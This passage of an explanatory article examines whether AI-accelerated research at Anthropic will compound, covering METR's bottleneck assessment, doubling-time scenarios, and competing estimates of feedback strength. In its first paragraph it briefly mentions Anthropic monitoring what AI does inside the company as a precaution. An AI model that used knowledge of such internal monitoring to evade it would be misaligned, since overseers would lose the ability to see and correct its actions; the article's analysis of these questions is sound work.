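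The words "observe or expect" made this possible. A company that acts on its expectations can take precautions before the acceleration shows up in scores, which the common threshold of Anterola and colleagues doesn't allow. Anthropic's precautions include making its models harder to steal and monitoring what AI does inside the company, both of which are more useful early. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check what Anthropic expects of future models, whereas Cotra could argue from METR's published findings that the pace was already high enough.

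### Whether each gain will lead to the next

A doubled pace doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. That depends on how much further progress it takes to speed up research again.

Suppose a company is making progress at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles again each time it makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. Going from twice to four times the old pace would take about nine months. The next doubling would take a little over four months and the one after that about two, because each happens at a higher speed. Mathematically, the pace would become infinite after about 17 months.

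Suppose instead that every doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before. Each would then take the same nine months, so the pace would still be very fast but would never explode. If every doubling required four times as much progress as the one before, the intervals would lengthen to 17 months and then to nearly three years, but the first doubling would look the same in all three cases.

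The case for strong feedback rests mainly on the fact that METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly hold back progress in the following twelve months. If AI keeps taking over research at the present rate and nothing slows it down, the gains compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this trend implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi notes that the acceleration came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025.

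METR was not confident in its final assessment of the bottlenecks, because its understanding of them changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so other researchers cannot use it to look for a limit that METR missed.

In the spring, Todd had argued that feedback was still weak. He accepted Greenblatt's estimate that Mythos Preview made researchers 1.6 times as productive, and calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. In AI Futures' default model, with Kokotajlo's median assumptions, a takeoff was still about two years away at that point, which would put it in the spring of 2028. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, is close to this.

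METR's estimate for October is well above Todd's figure for the spring. If both are roughly right, the effect of AI on the pace of research grew from a fifth to around four fifths in half a year, far faster than the weak-feedback view suggests. But the two estimates come from different methods, and METR's might have produced a higher figure for the spring than Todd's did.

Todd also suggested the price of renting computer chips as a sign that people outside the laboratories can follow. If AI makes research ideas and code plentiful while the supply of chips grows slowly, the price of chips should rise towards the value of the work that AI can do with them. Rental prices had normally fallen by about 30% a year as chips improved, but they rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote. He was unsure how to interpret the rise, since the popularity of AI programming tools could have raised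 prices without any acceleration in research.

The main current objection to strong feedback is that AI has sped up the parts of research that are easiest to measure. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data on real research tasks supports this, as does the poor quality of the tests that models designed for METR. If choosing the right question remains slow human work, it will limit the pace of research once AI does almost everything else, as code review already limits the pace at Anthropic.

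A limit on human judgement would make each doubling harder than the last, as in the slower futures described above, but it need not prevent the next one. A company can still gain a lot by running the experiments its researchers have already thought of. AI has produced at most one doubling so far, at a single company, so nobody can yet measure how the intervals between doublings are changing.
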